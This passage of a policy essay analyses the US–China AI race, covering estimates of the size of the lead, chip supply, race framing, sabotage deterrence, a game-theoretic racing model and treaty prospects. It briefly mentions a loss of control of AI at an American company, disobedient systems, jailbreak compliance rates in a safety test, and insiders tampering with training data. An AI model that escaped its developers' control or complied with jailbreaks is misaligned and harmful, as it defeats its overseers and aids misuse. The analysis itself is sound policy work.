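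Both views can be right if caution depends on the lead. A public that feels far ahead can insist on proof of safety, but a frightened government can overrule it. Aschenbrenner did not drop the earlier idea completely, since he warns that China could move faster by avoiding America's "unreasonable regulation and delay" as well as its sensible caution. That states an assumption his 2023 essay left unstated. But the permission argument is then weakest in a close race with China, the situation that would worry its intended readers most. If they fear that China is two months behind, they have little reason to expect society to stand in the way.

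### How long is the lead?

The American lead over China is well under a year by most measurements. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

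America's lead looked much smaller in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset overnight. Stanford University's AI Index had already found in April that the performance gap had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The American lead was clearer in hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, where the attacker can run any code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The leading American models achieved it in 20 on average. But the gap in hacking has narrowed too. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, quotes UK AISI's finding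 that two other leading open models, both Chinese, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

The size of the American lead also depends on how it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. A reader replying to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, noted that an American model had first passed that score on 23 April, six months earlier. But by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace China would need about ten months to make up the 12-point difference. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that developers in either country keep private.

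A six-month delay would therefore use up most of the lead, and perhaps all of it. This assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which tilmanr and Schaeffer dispute in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026). Part of China's ability comes from smuggled chips and from distillation, the training of a model on the output of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. If Chinese progress fell to half speed during a six-month American pause, a seven-month lead would shrink to four months instead of one, but nobody has measured how much Chinese progress would actually slow.

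### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) makes an argument close to the one Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It compares two versions of 2028, one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and one in which China is close behind. Anthropic expects that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent testing and governments would avoid regulating them. It also thinks a large lead would help the United States influence AI safety in China. To secure that lead, it wants tighter controls on chips, action against distillation, and more exports of American AI.

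Anthropic would profit from these measures, since they would hold back its cheaper competitors and help it sell abroad. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the related point about a later essay by Amodei that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's figures therefore need checking.

Anthropic's claims about chips hold up well. It cites an estimate that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI compared supplies of the fast memory that AI chips need, and found that Nvidia has 73 times as much as Huawei can use in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each unit of memory, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying these factors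 gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. By this measure Huawei is even further behind than Anthropic says, but the gap is narrowing, while Anthropic says it appears to be widening.

Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent American chips, so China has more computing power than Huawei's output alone provides. Anthropic quotes an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's computing power if it tightened its export controls. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the present ratio at about nine to one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI considers it one of China's largest, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

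This counts against one of Aschenbrenner's predictions. In 2024 he thought China would probably be able to make enough good chips within a few years, and that electricity supply, which China is good at expanding, would matter more. So far China has the electricity but not the chips. Policy could still change that. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Washington has lately moved to tighten restrictions instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all access to computing abroad.

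The evidence on safety is thinner. Anthropic writes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks. But these results concern misuse. A model that helps criminals may still obey its owner, so they are weak evidence about r, the chance that a Chinese developer would keep control of a superintelligence. The worst known loss of control happened at an American company.

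### Who could spend the lead?

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to use some of the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Parrack thinks the United States has room to do this, because its real advantage is computing power and not a few months of research. A country with nine times its rival's computing power could devote half of it to safety and still have four and a half times its rival's total for everything else. Ordinary safety rules would require far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the concrete demands at perhaps 1–2%.

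But no American developer owns all nine units. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies held equal shares, each would have 2.25 units to China's one, and only 1.125 after giving half to safety.

Each company also has rivals much closer than China. Abu Baker argues that a one-month slowdown needs only an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and perhaps Google, not a treaty. A company that stopped alone would soon fall behind. Anthropic set its record on Epoch AI's index with a model it released on 9 November, and OpenAI had roughly tied it by 17 November.

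## Does arguing from the race make the race worse?

Race framing means presenting AI policy, including safety policy, mainly as a contest that one's own country must win. The argument for it is that it reaches people who ignore appeals to caution, as Aschenbrenner hoped to do with his 2023 essay. Some of the most powerful people in American AI policy already think in terms of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such a president would probably reject a pause but might listen to an adviser who proposed research to help beat China.

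Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, argued from the race in the Wall Street Journal in June 2025. He pointed out that human feedback began as an alignment method and ended up making chatbots useful. He expected the country best at controlling AI to benefit most from it, and he wanted Americans to treat alignment like a new space race.

### The record in Washington

The best evidence that race framing can help alignment is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". It recommends a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding what happens inside AI models, controlling them, and making them resistant to attack. The plan's reason is that the armed forces cannot easily rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict, which is close to the control argument. But the plan set no budget for the programme,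 and it is hard to know whether arguments like Aschenbrenner's influenced the recommendation.

There is more evidence of people citing the race to argue against safety rules. Rendall and colleagues cite the same Action Plan as an example of the Trump administration opposing regulation for fear that America might lose ground to competitors. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In November 2024, five months after "Situational Awareness" came out, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing suggests that Aschenbrenner may have had some influence but doesn't prove it, and the recommendation was about reaching AGI first.

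Talk of a race does not determine every policy decision. The administration has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting AI chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently tried to race.

### What the first readers objected to

Two readers of the 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum anticipated this concern. One, posting as Agrippa, wrote that talking about geopolitics this way had "a very bad track record with other stuff such as nukes". Agrippa also asked who the essay was for, and whether the heads of AI companies were really China hawks who would slow down only to beat China. The other reader called the need to beat China a classic talking point that American AI companies use against regulation, and asked whether Aschenbrenner had links to any of them.

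Aschenbrenner used the talking point to urge companies to spend more on safety, but he could not choose which half of his argument people would remember. A developer facing the barrier in his permission argument can either meet its requirements or lobby to have it removed. Lobbying is likely to be cheaper than solving alignment, and "we must beat China" is a good slogan for it. The control argument is less open to this misuse, because lobbying cannot make a disobedient system obey.

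People also use the China argument selectively. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hands-off camp that opposes even testing models for their use as weapons, in case this lets China win, yet wants American companies to sell advanced chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose this camp, so their description may be unkind. Still, if someone worries about China only when a safety rule is under discussion, an argument that starts from China is unlikely to win them over to alignment.

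### Does such writing create the race?

The essay "Against Aschenbrenner", published on the same forum in the summer of 2024, makes a broader criticism. It uses securitisation theory, from international relations. According to this theory, something becomes a security issue only when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of, for example, a state, and the audience agrees. Measures that would normally be out of the question then become acceptable.

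The essay gives the example of a coal plant near a border. Its smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, but nobody expects that country to bomb the plant. If a missile from across the border killed only five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

The critic relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten cases of possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that attempts to protect humanity failed when the great powers put national survival first. In the 1940s, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy failed because of fear of falling behind in an arms race. Efforts on the ozone hole and biological weapons did better.

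The critic counts words in "Situational Awareness" to show which side Aschenbrenner is on. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, and three refer to the race with China. The counts are fair evidence of emphasis, and Aschenbrenner would hardly deny it, since he writes that superintelligence "is a matter of national security". But they leave out other ways of expressing worry about the danger to humanity. The chapter on China alone mentions "self-destruction" at least five times. Word counts also can't show whether a text changed what anyone did.

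The critic's main claim is that such writing helps bring about the race it describes. Once officials believe their country's survival depends on AI, they will hurry even if no rival is close. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War Americans feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. This also casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety, because a government that thinks it is fighting for survival may refuse to slow down even when it is well ahead.

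Aschenbrenner could answer that the rivalry with China is older than his essay and that governments would notice a technology this powerful anyway. Sears's cases do not settle whether talk of national security makes states less likely to cooperate. States that distrust each other are more likely to talk this way and less likely to cooperate, so distrust may explain both. National security language also does not always lead to racing. Hendrycks and colleagues call superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security", but they argue against a crash programme to build it.

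### Can anyone win?

Their reason is that a rival would sabotage the programme. A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would need a huge site that satellites could easily see, and they expect China to act before America finishes. China could plant insiders to tamper with the model or its training data, hack the cooling systems and power plants, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Burying the site would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building above ground.

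They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and could keep the peace if each side knows that a bid for dominance would fail. Without such restraint, they fear that officials would accept a more than 10% risk of losing control, just as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red". Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

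Rendall and colleagues are less sure that the threat of sabotage would work. They doubt cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think a government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, but by then it may be too late for deterrence.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepting for the sake of argument two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. America could avoid this if China had not noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could also try to keep the project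 secret, but such large data centres are difficult to hide. The remaining possibility is that China holds back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and America lacks the lead that Aschenbrenner wants as a safety margin.

If the same assumptions hold, AI is also harder to control. An advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for any rival to catch up, and that speed also leaves researchers the least time to develop new safety methods. Even if America controlled its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, which might end the democracy that winning the race was meant to protect.

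This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and be decisive, as Aschenbrenner did in 2024. It is weaker against someone who only wants America to keep a general lead in technology, an aim that Katzke and Futerman accept is different.

### How a race wears away safety

A race can be dangerous even if no team attacks another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

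A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The 1 − e here corresponds to L, the value of a rival's controlled victory, in the earlier calculation. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

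If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second-best team. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

This table uses the paper's formulas to work out the chance of disaster when μ is 2:

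| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, information makes the race more dangerous because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut corners. In a few cases, when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, it is safer for teams to know about each other than to know only about themselves, but it is always safest for them to know nothing. Today's AI companies are close to the case where teams know about each other, since outsiders publish comparisons of their models within days of release.

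The model can also be used to estimate the harm that race framing might do. Writing that persuades Americans to see a Chinese success as a catastrophe pushes e towards 1. With two fully informed teams, raising e from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 23% to 42%. But the model assumes that safety always slows a team down. If race framing funds alignment research that reduces this slowdown, or that makes systems more useful, as Rosenblatt expects, it could also reduce the danger.

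### Adding a minimum safety level

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, nobody can forbid the winner from using its system. Aschenbrenner says in effect in his 2023 essay that society will forbid it. The illustration below adds such a rule to the model, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e = 1 and a capability gap of 0.2. Without a rule, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Now suppose nobody may deploy a system with a safety level below 0.7. The second team gains nothing by going lower, so the leader can raise its level to 0.9 and still finish first. The chance of disaster falls to 10%. The leader no longer has to choose between being careful and winning, which is the change in incentives Aschenbrenner hopes for.

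But if only the leader's country enforces the minimum, the leader needs a safety level of at least 0.7 while its rival can choose anything. If the leader stays at 0.7, a rival that is 0.2 behind wins with any level below 0.5, and the chance of disaster is still about 50%. To beat a rival willing to drop every precaution, the leader would need a gap of more than 0.7. With a gap of 0.2, the highest minimum its country could enforce without losing is 0.2, which the leader would have chosen anyway.

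A national rule might work better in a commercial race, because foreign companies must follow it to sell in that country. It wouldn't constrain a foreign army that uses its own system. The illustration also assumes that inspectors can measure safety, and so far they often can't.

### Treaty or breakthrough?

A minimum that binds both countries would be a treaty, and Aschenbrenner does not think one would hold. In "Situational Awareness" he calls the hope "fanciful", because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also realise that a country a few months behind might never catch up. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly keeping a few more. With superintelligence, a country that broke the treaty could gain a decisive advantage. He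 would rather America first took a lead that China knew it could not close, then offered to leave China alone and share the benefits in return for safety rules.

Rendall and colleagues find this plan unclear. It assumes that China would not start a war while it still had a chance, and that the American government would care about a safety regime once it had won the race.

Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could hold because neither country would want to be the only one racing. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs match their table only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) So each country does better by racing if it expects the other to race, and by holding back if it expects the other to hold back.

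If t is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is therefore better whenever t is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even quite poor inspections could be enough. But this threshold depends on the value of racing while the rival holds back, which is set at 2 here. If a government values that outcome at 9, it needs t to be above 50%. At 10 or more, it should race however much it trusts its rival. Aschenbrenner expects the winner to be able to dictate terms, so his figure would be high. Katzke and Futerman's is low because they expect war, loss of control or a takeover at home to spoil the victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

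Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, answered Aschenbrenner in June 2024. He agreed that superintelligence was probably five to fifteen years away, but thought a ban was much more feasible than solving alignment in that time. He argued that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several scientific breakthroughs in a field that has made slow progress, and then needs a large government bureaucracy to apply them without a serious mistake. He compared this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock within a few years. He thought a ban was more realistic because governments routinely ban less dangerous things. As a first step, he wanted to confine advanced AI development to a few monitored computing centres, with the same rules for every country that signed and no exceptions for governments.

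Some readers of Bensinger's post thought he made a ban sound too easy. One said that "get everyone to agree with me" is the first step of many terrible plans, and that a ban could end in catastrophe if governments' willpower slipped even a little. This reader thought the two sides disagreed because they had different estimates of the risk of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, as Aschenbrenner did in 2023, will see a ban as a bigger gamble than alignment, while someone who puts it at 90% will see alignment as the bigger gamble.

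Another reader drew what I think is the most useful distinction in the exchange, between believing that AGI is powerful and believing that nobody can control it. Two governments that believe only that AGI is powerful will race, but if both believe that nobody can control it, neither has much to gain from cheating.

Either way, each country would need to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because satellites can spot very large data centres, and auditors and whistleblowers can help with the rest. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, which would leave much less for satellites to detect.

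### Is China racing?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, the race Aschenbrenner wants to win is partly an American invention. Bensinger thought in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had very little appetite for AGI. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

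This evidence has limits. A government racing in secret would also say little in public, and Chinese companies are certainly competing hard, whatever Beijing's aims. Aschenbrenner also predicted an extraordinary Chinese effort only once China's leaders took AGI seriously. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, since they warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

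Meanwhile, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, which former American officials described as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that in September the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time.

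Xi Jinping then visited Washington and told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

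So race framing has not stopped the two countries from talking, although a strict reading of "Against Aschenbrenner" might suggest it would. But an incident channel does not require either country to slow down, submit to inspections or meet a minimum safety standard, as a treaty might. Its main value may be what the two governments learn from it. Reports of accidents could persuade both that superintelligence is hard to control, without revealing as much about who is ahead as a comparison of their best models would.
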